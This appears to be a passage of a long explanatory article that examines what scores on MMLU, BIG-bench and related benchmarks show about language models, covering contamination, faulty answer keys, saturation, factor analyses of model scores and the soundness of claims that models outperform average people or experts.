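*ReSyn* (2026) reports that a smaller model, with about seven billion parameters, scored lower than a rule that always gives the most common correct answer for each task. Training the model on automatically generated reasoning problems raised its accuracy from about 11% to 14.3%, a relative gain of 27%.

A low score can also mean that the scoring program couldn't find an answer in the model's text. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* reports how often this happened with five open models.

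| Model | Accuracy | Harmonic mean | No answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 20.2% | 5.3% | 49.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.1% | 4.0% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 17.2% | 5.5% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9% | 3.1% | 42.9% |

Llama 3.3 and GPT-OSS have almost the same accuracy, but for different reasons. Llama 3.3 nearly always gave an answer, and about 21% of its answers were right. GPT-OSS gave a readable answer to only 42% of the questions, and about 46% of those answers were right. It may have finished mainly the easier questions, so the 46% probably overstates its ability on the full set. GPT-OSS's typical response was about nine times as long as Llama 3.3's, and some responses may have hit a length limit before reaching an answer. Length cannot fully explain the missing answers, because Llama 3.1 8B wrote short responses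 and still failed to give a readable answer 43% of the time.

Question length can also affect a model's score. *Think Twice* counts a question as wrong if it does not fit into the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. That is reasonable for judging whether a model can do the task at all, but the score then reflects limits on both input length and reasoning.

### Scores in 2026

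Open models improved quickly after the first results. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) gave these scores. They are ordinary averages over questions, so they are comparable to the 54.2% from early 2025, not the 44.8%.

| Model | Parameters | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 74.4% | 85.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion, 3.8 billion active at a time | 64.8% | 82.6% |
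| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 53.0% | 77.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 billion | 33.1% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 billion | 21.9% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 19.3% | 67.6% |

A 12-billion-parameter open model now roughly matches the best result of early 2025 on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, and Gemma 4 31B exceeds it by 20 points. Stronger models may well score higher, since Gemma 4 31B ranked only 43rd in June 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's blind comparisons of answers.

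Gemma 4 31B leads its predecessor of similar size, Gemma 3 27B, by 55 points on BIG-Bench Extra Hard but by only 18 on MMLU-Pro. The smallest Gemma 4 model scores slightly higher than Gemma 3 27B on BIG-Bench Extra Hard but trails it by almost 8 points on MMLU-Pro. One likely reason is that Gemma 4 introduced a "thinking mode", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This helps with puzzles that contain all the necessary information, but it cannot supply facts that a small model never stored. Google DeepMind also changed the models' design and training, so the scores do not isolate the effect of thinking.

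Memorised answers are less likely to explain the jump, because the initial training data for Gemma 4 ends in January 2025, a month before Kazemi and colleagues released BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Some of the questions could still have been in the post-training data, for which the technical report gives no cutoff date.

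## Do high scores on these tests show broad capability?

Researchers can't observe a capability such as mathematical reasoning directly, so they infer it from a model's answers to particular questions. How far they can trust that inference depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability people take it to measure.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, uses mazes to explain the difference between performance and capability. A system that solves 80% of a set of mazes may have done so because the mazes were easy. Saying that it can reliably solve mazes up to a certain size describes the system itself, and remains true if the mix of mazes changes. MMLU and BIG-bench scores measure performance, like the 80% figure, so inferring broad capability from them requires further argument.

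### Breadth and correlated scores

The breadth of the tests is one reason to think high scores show broad capability. A developer can prepare a model for a single exam, but preparing it for MMLU's 57 subjects, from virology to accounting, isn't very different from teaching it those subjects. Preparing it for only one subject has little effect on the overall score, since even a 10-point gain in accuracy on Professional Law, the largest subject, adds only about 1 point.

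Scores on different tests also tend to rise together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the models with scores on both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the two scores had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. MMLU mostly tests factual knowledge and BIG-Bench Hard mostly consists of puzzles, so models that do well on both must have something that helps with each. Krakauer notes that the models' range of release dates inflates the correlation, because early models did badly at everything and later ones do well at everything.

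High correlations alone do not show what the tests measure. Kearns sets out two conditions from psychology. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on a mathematics test correlate as strongly with scores on a geography quiz as with scores on another mathematics test, the correlations are evidence only that some models are better at benchmarks, not that there is a separate mathematical ability.

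### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a method for finding out whether a few hidden variables could explain many correlations. It starts from a table with one row per model and one column per test. The researcher computes the correlation between every pair of tests, then looks for a hidden variable, called a factor, that could have produced those correlations. With a single factor, the assumption is that

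score on a test = loading × factor + error.

Each test's loading measures how strongly its scores depend on the factor. The error covers everything specific to that test, such as confusing instructions. If all scores are in standard units, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings.

For example, suppose law and medicine scores correlate at 0.72, law and algebra at 0.63, and medicine and algebra at 0.56. Loadings of 0.9 for law, 0.8 for medicine and 0.7 for algebra reproduce all three correlations. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor accounts for. Here the squares are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, which average 0.65, so the factor accounts for about 65% of the variation across the three tests. With real data the match is never perfect, and researchers add factors until the remaining differences are small.

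The method finds a pattern, but researchers have to interpret it. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores on tests of mental ability. Psychologists call this factor *g*, or general intelligence, and still disagree about whether it corresponds to anything in the brain.

### A general factor in model scores

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for such a factor among models on Hugging Face's leaderboard. They began with 3,862 models, many of them near-copies, and kept 591 that seemed distinct. Nine of their 12 tests consisted of MMLU questions. The other three were HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test commonsense sentence completion, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

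Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human mental ability, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. A group of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions had the highest loading on that factor, at 0.96. Ilić and Gignac had also expected to find four narrower abilities, including reading and quantitative knowledge, but found only one, which combined reading with subject knowledge.

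The choice of tests explains some of the correlation between scores. Nine of the 12 tests share MMLU's four-option format, so a model that cannot connect answers to letters will do badly on all nine, whatever it knows. None of the 12 involves spatial reasoning. Ilić and Gignac also dropped questions whose results did not rise with scores on the rest of the test, which tends to push correlations up. Models don't get tired during a long test, so their scores contain less random error than people's. But among the six shortest tests, with at most 53 questions each, the average correlation was still 0.63.

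Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or only "achievement" (the result of training on similar material). They could not tell from the 12 tests because they did not know what was in the models' training data.

### What model size has to do with it

Larger models scored higher on the general factor. Its correlation with the number of parameters was 0.54, and most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters. The factor may therefore just be a measure of size.

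Kearns makes that argument with data on 4,395 models and 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks from a later version of the leaderboard. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. The correlation reached 0.93 for two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list, and fell to 0.11 between judging sentences about sports and working out who is lying, so some abilities look separate. Controlling for parameter count lowered the average only to 0.48, so among models of equal size, those that rank high on one task still tend to rank high on others.

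An ordinary factor analysis of these scores gave one dominant factor, with 72% of the variation that all the factors together explained. A model's size predicted about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then made two changes. One was to include size as a cause of the abilities. The other was to assume an S-shaped relationship between ability and score instead of a straight line, since accuracy levels off near chance at the bottom and near 100% at the top. The dominant factor gave way to three, with these shares of the explained variation:

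| Share | Tasks that depend on it most |
|---|---|
| 41% | Counting objects, reading tables, simple formulas, film recommendations |
| 36% | Sarcasm, humorous names, judging causes |
| 14% | Following a sequence of events, tracking shuffled objects |

Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is an illusion that comes from ignoring size is stronger than the results support. The analysis gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) when it used the S-shaped relationship but left out size, so the change of curve accounts for most of the difference. A factor can also track size and still reflect real ability. If researchers tested children from 5 to 15, they would find a general factor that tracks age closely, and the older children would really be more capable. The study does show that how dominant the general factor looks depends on the statistical model.

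The factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer applied a related method, principal component analysis, to MMLU, two mathematics tests and a programming test. One component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length. Four models are far too few to establish a trend. Saturation could also produce this pattern, because once all models score about 90% on MMLU, the small remaining differences are partly noise.

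For the open models of early 2024, a high MMLU score was good evidence of high scores on other written tests. But the correlations only compare models with one another, so they don't show how capable any of them is. Memorised answers could also produce a general factor, since training data that included one popular test probably included others.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. MMLU is especially exposed to it because its questions came from free websites and the full test has been public since 2020. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) describes several ways contamination can happen. Training data may include the test's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Post-training question sets may include similar questions, and a developer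 may deliberately add test questions to raise a score.

Researchers with access to a model's training data can search it for the test questions, but others have to rely on indirect evidence. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for nine questions from each MMLU subject, 513 in all. They flagged the 13.8% of questions for which the search results contained both the exact text of the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. A model could have been trained on these questions, but the search results do not show that it memorised them.

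They also hid one of the wrong options and asked six models to restore it. Someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer but has little basis for guessing the exact wording of a wrong one. On average, the models restored it word for word in 14% of cases. Even exact matches don't prove memorisation, because some options are predictable. If three options are "True, True", "True, False" and "False, True", the fourth is obvious. The paper's higher headline figure, 72.5% of questions, is weaker evidence because it also counts partial matches and cases in which a model filled in a missing word of the question, which can often be guessed from context.

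Developers can remove exact copies of test questions from their training data, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, worked solutions and discussions may remain and still lead a model to the answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the next crawl of the web may also pick up questions from a previously clean test.

Contamination is also harder to detect in reasoning models. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately trained a model on test questions from mathematics and science benchmarks, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Afterwards, three detection methods had average AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. When such a detector finds no contamination, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model was not trained on the test questions.

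### How much scores fall on new questions

A more direct approach is to reword the questions. A model that understands a subject should do about as well on the reworded questions, while one that memorised the originals may not. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in MMLU and five other tests, then tested 34 models on them. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. The original wording therefore seems to inflate scores without greatly changing which models look best.

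Heavier rewriting of test questions causes larger falls in scores. *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo did 15.7% worse on MMLU questions after an automated system altered them according to five rules. Scores fell less on BIG-Bench Hard, but the researchers applied only two of the five rules there, so the smaller fall may not mean that models had memorised less of it.

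Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a replacement for MMLU from other questions in *MMLU-CF*. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 3,000 web domains, filtered them, and reworded the ones they kept. They also shuffled the options and, in about half of the questions, replaced one option with "None of the other choices". They published 10,000 of these questions and kept another 10,000 secret as the test set. If a model scores much higher on the public half than on the secret half, the public half has probably leaked into its training data. In 2024 the scores on the two halves differed by about 1 point at most.

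| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF, secret questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 73.4% | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.3% | 68.8% | 17.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.3% | 63.7% | 18.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13.1 |

Contamination cannot explain the whole difference, because Zhao and colleagues also chose harder questions, which would lower every model's score. They had GPT-4o rate difficulty from 0 to 9 and selected questions centred on 6, whereas nearly a third of MMLU's questions were rated below 4.

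The differences between models are more informative. Llama 3.3 leads the older Llama 3 by more than 4 points on MMLU, but the two are level on the new questions. Some of that lead may come from contamination, or from training on material that resembles MMLU without copying it. The newer model may also have improved mainly on easier questions, which the difficulty ratings cannot rule out.

GPT-4o got 73.4% of these harder, reworded questions right, far above chance, so it must have learned a great deal that applies to questions outside MMLU. Contamination is a good reason to distrust a lead of a few points, but it is a poor explanation for the rise in MMLU scores from 44% for GPT-3 to almost 90% for GPT-4o.

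### Wrong answer keys

Some of MMLU's questions have no correct option, several correct options, or the wrong option marked as correct. *Are We Done with MMLU?* introduced MMLU-Redux to measure how many. It contains 5,700 questions, 100 chosen at random from each of the 57 subjects, which 14 experts checked by hand. The experts looked up the original source where they could find it. For each question, they checked whether the wording and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether the answer key marked that option.

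More than 9% of the questions in the sample had an error. After adjusting for the sample giving small subjects as much weight as large ones, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of the questions in the whole test have errors. Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions. In a Formal Logic question, two formulas differ only by a pair of brackets and mean the same thing, but only one is marked correct. An Econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

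Identifying such errors takes some judgment. Three annotators labelled five of the subjects, and their agreement ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The estimate of 6.49% is therefore approximate, but errors are common enough to matter.

Errors in the questions can change how models rank. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th in Virology, with 57%, when all 100 questions counted, and tied for first, with 93%, when only the 43 sound questions counted. Such changes are large partly because each of those 43 questions was worth more than 2 percentage points.

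Errors in a test's answer key usually lower the score of a model that knows the subject, so they are a weak objection to the claim that high scorers know a lot. They also distort measurements of calibration, because a confident and correct answer counts as a mistake when the key is wrong.

The exception is that a model that memorised the test can match a wrong key, which knowledge alone would not allow. In Professional Law and Formal Logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, and the researchers suggest this may be a sign of memorisation. Some of the law questions could be matched without it. They do not specify which country's law applies, but a test-taker who assumes American law will often match the key.

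### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Krakauer fitted a growth curve to the best MMLU score at each date and estimated a ceiling of 94%. The best models have since scored slightly higher, reaching 95.1% in Cacioli's study.

Wrong answer keys help to explain why scores have stopped there. With 6.49% of the questions faulty, a model would score about 95.1% if it answered every sound question correctly and matched the key on a quarter of the faulty ones, as random guessing would. This figure agrees exactly with the best scores only by coincidence, because many faulty questions still have a key that a knowledgeable person would choose. But near this level, a higher score may reflect a better match with the key's mistakes as much as better knowledge.

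Saturation therefore makes MMLU a poor test for ranking the leading models, and MMLU-Pro is now only slightly better. But saturation does not undermine the conclusion that all of these models have most of the knowledge that MMLU tests.

A high overall MMLU score can hide a weakness in one subject. A model that missed half of the 100 Medical Genetics questions would lose less than 0.4 percentage points on the whole test. Judging breadth therefore requires the 57 subject scores as well as the average.

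### Exams made for people

An exam can be valid for people but not for models. Burden imagines a dog that scores zero on a human intelligence test because it can't read, although it clearly has some intelligence. Burden calls this a failure of external validity, meaning that the test isn't valid for a different kind of test-taker. With language models, a test may instead overstate ability, since the models have read far more than any human candidate.

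We can infer a lot about a human candidate from a medical licensing exam because certain abilities occur together in people. Someone who can answer its questions has normally also spent years in hospitals, talked to patients and learned to notice when something is wrong. A model can learn the answers without any of this. GPT-3 already had an unusual combination of abilities, doing much better on College Medicine than on Elementary Mathematics.

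One reply is that researchers can measure which scores go together among models, as Ilić and Gignac did and as Kearns did, instead of assuming that abilities combine in models as they do in people. These correlations give MMLU some predictive validity, but nearly all the results that its scores help to predict are scores on other short written tests. Kearns acknowledges that the BIG-Bench Hard tasks are contrived and bear little resemblance to real situations.

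Scores on one written test may also fail to predict scores on another. In Krakauer's data, the correlation between MMLU-Pro and a test of short programming problems was only 0.04. Few models had scores on both, so the correlation could easily change with more data. Still, it is a reason not to treat a high score on academic questions as evidence of every other skill.

### High averages and unreliable answers

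A model that scores 95% on MMLU might fail predictably, on the same 5% of questions every time, or it might have a 5% chance of failing any given question. The score does not distinguish between these cases, because evaluators normally ask each question once, in one wording.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured this kind of reliability on easy tasks. The researchers wrote 544 prompts in families of four closely related variants. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Others involve simple arithmetic, everyday physics or following a formatting instruction. The researchers gave the prompts repeatedly to 18 models.

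The top five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. They solved every family when one success was enough to count it as solved, but only 85.8% of families on average (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to get every variant right. Across the 18 models, the strict score was 7.6 to 80.1 points lower than the lenient one. The leading models evidently had the necessary abilities but did not apply them every time.

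Simple arithmetic explains much of the top models' drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all four prompts in a family right about 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴), and will make at least one error in about one family in nine. For the same reason, a model with a high benchmark average can be unsuitable for a job that requires many steps to all go right.

The figures overstate how often these models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries and the failure would seem absurd to people. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which MMLU and BIG-bench do not test. More reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with text. The same models may therefore be more reliable on written academic questions, but a single MMLU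 score is not enough to confirm this.

### What a score supports

A score of 92% on MMLU means that, with a particular prompt and scoring method, a model's answers matched the key on 92% of the questions. Even the prompt's punctuation can affect the score. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that when only the separator character in the prompt was changed, Llama 3.1 70B's MMLU score ranged from 64.2% to 80.2%, and the scores of three smaller models varied by 18 to 29 points.

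A score far above chance in most subjects also supports the broader claim that the model can recall and apply much of what written exams in those subjects cover. The evidence is stronger if the model also does well on reworded or secret questions. If one model leads another by 20 points when both are tested the same way, it will probably do better on most other written tests too, but a lead of 1 or 2 points is too small to support that prediction.

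Claims that a model can do a job, or do anything reliably, need a different kind of evidence. Burden recommends measuring how a model's success varies with task difficulty, as in the maze example. For the BIG-bench puzzle about people swapping balls, an evaluator could report the longest chain of swaps that a model follows correctly at least 99 times in 100. A user with a similar tracking problem could compare that number with the length of their own problem, but an average over 23 unrelated tasks would help them little.

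## What does it mean that a model outperforms the average human?

When researchers claim that a model outperforms people, they usually describe the model's score in much more detail than the human one. On MMLU, the usual human figures are 34.5% for people without special training and 89.8% for experts. On BIG-bench, they are the average and best scores of a team of raters. Google used these figures to claim in 2022 that its PaLM model did better than the average person, and in 2023 that Gemini Ultra did better than experts.

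### The human scores on MMLU

Hendrycks and colleagues got the 34.5% from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Random guessing gives 25%, so luck could account for much of that score. If the workers guessed at random whenever they didn't know an answer, they knew (34.5 − 25) / 75, or about 13%, of the answers. The same calculation gives about 25% for GPT-3 in 2020. The 13% is plausible, because few people without training can answer questions about virology, econometrics or American law.

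Still, the score may understate what the workers could do. The paper does not state how many there were, how much they were paid or whether they had any reason to try hard. A worker who is paid a fixed amount per question earns more by answering quickly. If the workers had answered half of the questions at random, they would have scored 25% on those and needed 44% on the rest to reach 34.5% overall. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, so on that assumption it only matched people who were trying. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would be consistent with the published figure.

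Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the 89.8% expert accuracy on MMLU from the exams that supplied its questions, rather than by giving experts the test. For each exam, they looked for the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile. On the United States Medical Licensing Examination, for example, that accuracy is about 87%. Where they could not find a figure, they made an educated guess.

The result combines a top medical candidate's score in medicine with a top law candidate's score in law, and so on through the 57 subjects, so it doesn't describe any single person. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that people master several subjects but lack the breadth of a model. Someone who scored 90% in five subjects and 50% in the other 52 would average only 53.5%. GPT-4, which scored 86.4%, would have a much higher average than that person but might still score lower in all five of their best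 subjects.

The estimate could also be wrong by several points. If half of the subject figures were guesses that averaged 5 points too high, the overall figure would be 2.5 points too high. Another problem is that the exam candidates took real exams, while models answer MMLU's questions, about 6.5% of which have errors such as wrong answer keys. An expert who got 89.8% of the sound questions right, and matched the key on only a quarter of the faulty ones, would score 85.6% on MMLU, although the true effect is probably smaller.

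### The raters on BIG-bench

The BIG-bench organisers had people attempt the same tasks as the models. The abstract of the BIG-bench paper calls these people expert raters, while *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* describes them only as a team of humans. The tasks range from chess to Hindu mythology, so even an expert rater would have been a beginner at many of them.

*Toward Next-Gen Language Models* says the raters could search the internet. A secondary account, systems-analysis.ru's *Big-Bench Hard*, says they could do so only sometimes. A search engine gives people a large advantage on a mythology question over a model that must rely on what it learned in training, but it helps little with a puzzle about who holds which ball after several swaps. The human scores therefore measure different things on different tasks.

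systems-analysis.ru lists other problems. The raters worked for limited periods and answered only a sample of each task's questions. Some tasks changed in format or content while the rating was going on, and some instructions were hard to follow. For these reasons, the researchers who created BIG-Bench Hard warned against treating a score above the average rater's as proof of human-level reasoning.

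The average rater scored far below the best one. On the mythology questions, the average rater scored about 61%, the best model about 76%, and the best rater 100%. In the original study, no model beat the best rater on any task.

The average human score can be low because a few people misunderstood the task. If three of five raters score 90% and the other two misread the instructions and score 30%, the average is 66%. A model that scores 70% beats this average but does worse than three of the five raters.

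The best score, in contrast, is partly luck when each person answers few questions. Suppose ten raters each answer ten questions and each has an 80% chance of getting any question right. The chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about two in three, although none has a true accuracy above 80%. The best rater can also differ from task to task. Like the expert figure for MMLU, an average of the best scores may therefore be higher than any individual could achieve.

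### PaLM and the average person

PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, was Google's largest language model in 2022. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reported that PaLM, given five solved examples in each prompt, did better on 58 BIG-bench tasks than the average of the people who attempted them. BIG-bench had more than 150 tasks at the time. Google used these 58 because it was also comparing PaLM with two earlier models, Gopher and Chinchilla, on a common set of tasks, so they may not be representative of the whole benchmark.

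InfoQ's *Google Trains 540 Billion Parameter AI Language Model PaLM* (2022) reported that PaLM surpassed average human performance on BIG-bench but did not mention that the result covered only 58 tasks.

The models of 2022 looked much weaker when their scores were averaged over all the tasks. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best of them scored below 20 on BIG-bench's normalised scale, on which human experts should score close to 100. This doesn't contradict Google's claim, because the two results cover different sets of tasks and an average rater is much easier to outperform than an expert.

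Synced's *Google & Stanford Team Applies Chain-of-Thought Prompting to Surpass Human Performance* (2022) reports that PaLM beat the average rater on 65% of tasks, or about 38 if that share refers to the 58 tasks. The share depends on which tasks one counts. Figures from systems-analysis.ru imply that the best model of the time beat the average rater on 42 (54%) of the 78 tasks that had human scores, enough examples and simple scoring.

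The 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard were chosen because no model had yet beaten the average rater on them. They show that comparing models with raters by overall average can give a different result from counting the tasks each model wins. These are the results that systems-analysis.ru gives for the largest models in the 2022 study. InstructGPT is the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback.

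| | Average score | Tasks above the average rater |
|---|---|---|
| Average rater | 67.7% | |
| Best rater | 94.4% | 23 of 23 |
| PaLM, direct answers | 52.3% | 6 of 23 |
| PaLM, written reasoning | 65.2% | 10 of 23 |
| InstructGPT, direct answers | 51.8% | 4 of 23 |
| InstructGPT, written reasoning | 68.4% | 15 of 23 |
| Codex, direct answers | 56.6% | 5 of 23 |
| Codex, written reasoning | 73.9% | 17 of 23 |

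With written reasoning, InstructGPT's average was less than one point above the average rater's, but it scored higher on 15 of the 23 tasks. It must have led narrowly on many of those and trailed by a wide margin on some of the others. It would be accurate to call this result either a tie with the average person or a win on two thirds of the tasks.

PaLM beat the average rater on six of these tasks even when it answered directly. We would expect this if some of the tasks had been selected because of an unlucky run or a poorly suited prompt.

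Later models scored well above the average rater. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) gives 83.6% for Gemini Ultra and 83.1% for GPT-4 on BIG-Bench Hard, both prompted with three solved examples that include reasoning. By 2024, several models scored above 90%, close to the best raters' 94.4%.

### Gemini Ultra and the experts

In December 2023, *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) called Gemini Ultra the "first model to outperform human experts on MMLU". The model scored 90.04%, just above the estimate of 89.8% for experts, using an elaborate prompting method that Google called uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought. With the ordinary prompt, it scored about 6 points below the expert estimate, so the claim depends on the prompting method.

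The method works as follows for each question:

1. The model writes 32 separate solutions, each with its own reasoning and final answer. The solutions differ because the software draws tokens at random.
2. The software counts how many of the solutions reach each answer.
3. If the share that agree on the most common answer is above a set threshold, that answer is final.
4. Otherwise, the software ignores the 32 solutions and uses the answer that the model considers most likely without any reasoning.

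Google chose each model's threshold using the validation questions, then applied it to the test. An appendix to the technical report compares this method with two simpler ones.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, without reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Majority of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| Majority if agreement is high enough, otherwise the direct answer | 90.0% | 87.3% |

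Combining methods that score 84% and 85% can give 90% if each method does better on a different part of the test. Google did not explain Gemini Ultra's gain this way, but a made-up example that matches all three of the model's scores shows what the gain requires. Suppose agreement is above the threshold on 80% of the questions.

| | Direct answer | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement, 80% of questions | 88.5% | 96% |
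| Low agreement, 20% of questions | 66% | 41% |
| All questions | 84% | 85% |

Taking the majority answer in the first row and the direct answer in the second gives 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 66 = 90%. In this example, reasoning lowers accuracy by 25 points on the questions where the solutions disagree. If agreement were low on 40% of the questions instead of 20%, a loss of 12.5 points on those questions would lower overall accuracy by the same amount. Google similarly explains that reasoning may do more harm than good when a model's solutions are inconsistent. GPT-4 apparently did not have this problem, because the threshold did not improve its majority score.

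Google tuned the threshold on separate questions, so the tuning did not itself inflate the result. The method is also fully automatic, so 90% is a valid score for the whole procedure. But the procedure can use 33 answers to one question, while the exam candidates behind the expert figure each gave only one. Google also used the best of several methods for its headline score. GPT-4 was slightly ahead of Google's model with direct answers and more than 2 points ahead with a plain majority vote.

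Even with the best method, the lead over the expert estimate was only 0.24 points, or about 34 questions out of 14,042. Sampling error alone could account for that. If we treat the test as a random sample of similar questions, the standard error of a 90% score is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 14,042) ≈ 0.0025,

or a quarter of a percentage point. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, half a point in either direction. Gemini Ultra's score is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 89.5% to 90.5%, a range that includes 89.8%.

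The sampling error is also the smallest source of doubt. About 900 of the test's questions have errors, and the expert estimate could be off by several points. The evidence supports the claim that Gemini Ultra, with this procedure, scored about as high as the estimate for experts, but does not establish that it outperformed them.

### The case against "superhuman" claims

Similar problems affected the tests that came before MMLU. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how researchers had measured people on SuperGLUE and on SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia. They concluded that, although the best systems beat people on 6 of SuperGLUE's 10 scores, which cover eight tasks and two diagnostic sets, neither test justified claims that these systems had superhuman abilities.

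One problem was that people and systems answered different numbers of questions. On BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task with yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test set, while systems answered the whole set. People scored 89.0%, and one of the leading systems scored 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the margin of error on the human score is about 6 points either way, so a 3.4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

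Researchers also combined people's answers in different ways. On some tasks they took a majority vote among five people, and on another they averaged individual scores, which can give a very different result. If five people each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently, their average is 80%, but their majority answer is right 94% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because people often find the same questions hard. The same issue affects Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra's combined answers with the scores of individual candidates.

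Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and for some tasks the researchers did not report it. Low pay may have led to careless answers. Declerck and colleagues also found wrong answer keys. In one question, the passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer marked correct is that it is bad to wash your hair with it. A person who reads the passage carefully is marked wrong, while a system may be marked right if the training questions contain similar mistakes or other accidental patterns.

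Much of this criticism also applies to MMLU and BIG-bench, though the examples do not come from them. The number and pay of MMLU's crowd workers are unknown, and BIG-bench's raters answered only samples of the questions. Wei and colleagues, who called for more rigorous human baselines in a 2025 paper, objected that developers claim scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. Declerck and colleagues conceded that their objections do not prove that people are still better than the systems. Showing that would also require a fair comparison.

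### Why the size of the lead matters

Flaws in a human baseline matter most when the scores are close. The best models now score about 95% on MMLU, about 60 points above the crowd workers' 34.5%. Even if the workers' score came from only 100 answers, its margin of error would be about 9 points. Carelessness cannot plausibly explain the gap either, because workers capable of 90% would have to click at random on about 85% of the questions to score 34.5%.

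Contamination may inflate the models' scores, but not enough to change this conclusion. Even on the harder, secret questions of MMLU-CF, GPT-4o scored more than twice what the crowd workers scored on the original test.

Current models therefore outperform ordinary people without special preparation on MMLU. They also outperform the average rater on BIG-Bench Hard, although the lead is closer to 25 points. These comparisons are about test performance, and whether they extend to the abilities the tests are meant to measure is a question of construct validity.

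The comparison with experts is less clear. A score of 95.1% is 5.3 points above the expert estimate of 89.8%, a much larger lead than Gemini Ultra had in 2023, but the estimate is partly guesswork. Probably no single person could match today's best models across all 57 subjects, because nobody has expert knowledge of everything from virology to accounting. A virologist might well match them on the virology questions, but testing that would require virologists' scores on the same questions, ideally with a corrected answer key.

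### What a sound human baseline needs

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published by Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a way to compare AI systems with people on ten broad abilities, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each ability, they would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. People and systems should get the same instructions, solved examples, answer format and access to outside tools.

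BIG-bench did not test people and models under equal conditions if its raters could search the web and the models could not. For MMLU, equal conditions would mean showing people the same five solved questions that a model sees and deciding in advance whether either side may use a search engine.

Burnell and colleagues would then report the percentage of people that a system outperforms, which is more informative than a comparison with the average. In the earlier example with five raters, the model that scored 70% was above the average but outperformed only two of the five, or 40%. A system above the median would outperform at least half of the sample. For a stricter standard, the researchers prefer the 99th percentile to the single best score, partly because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to calculate.

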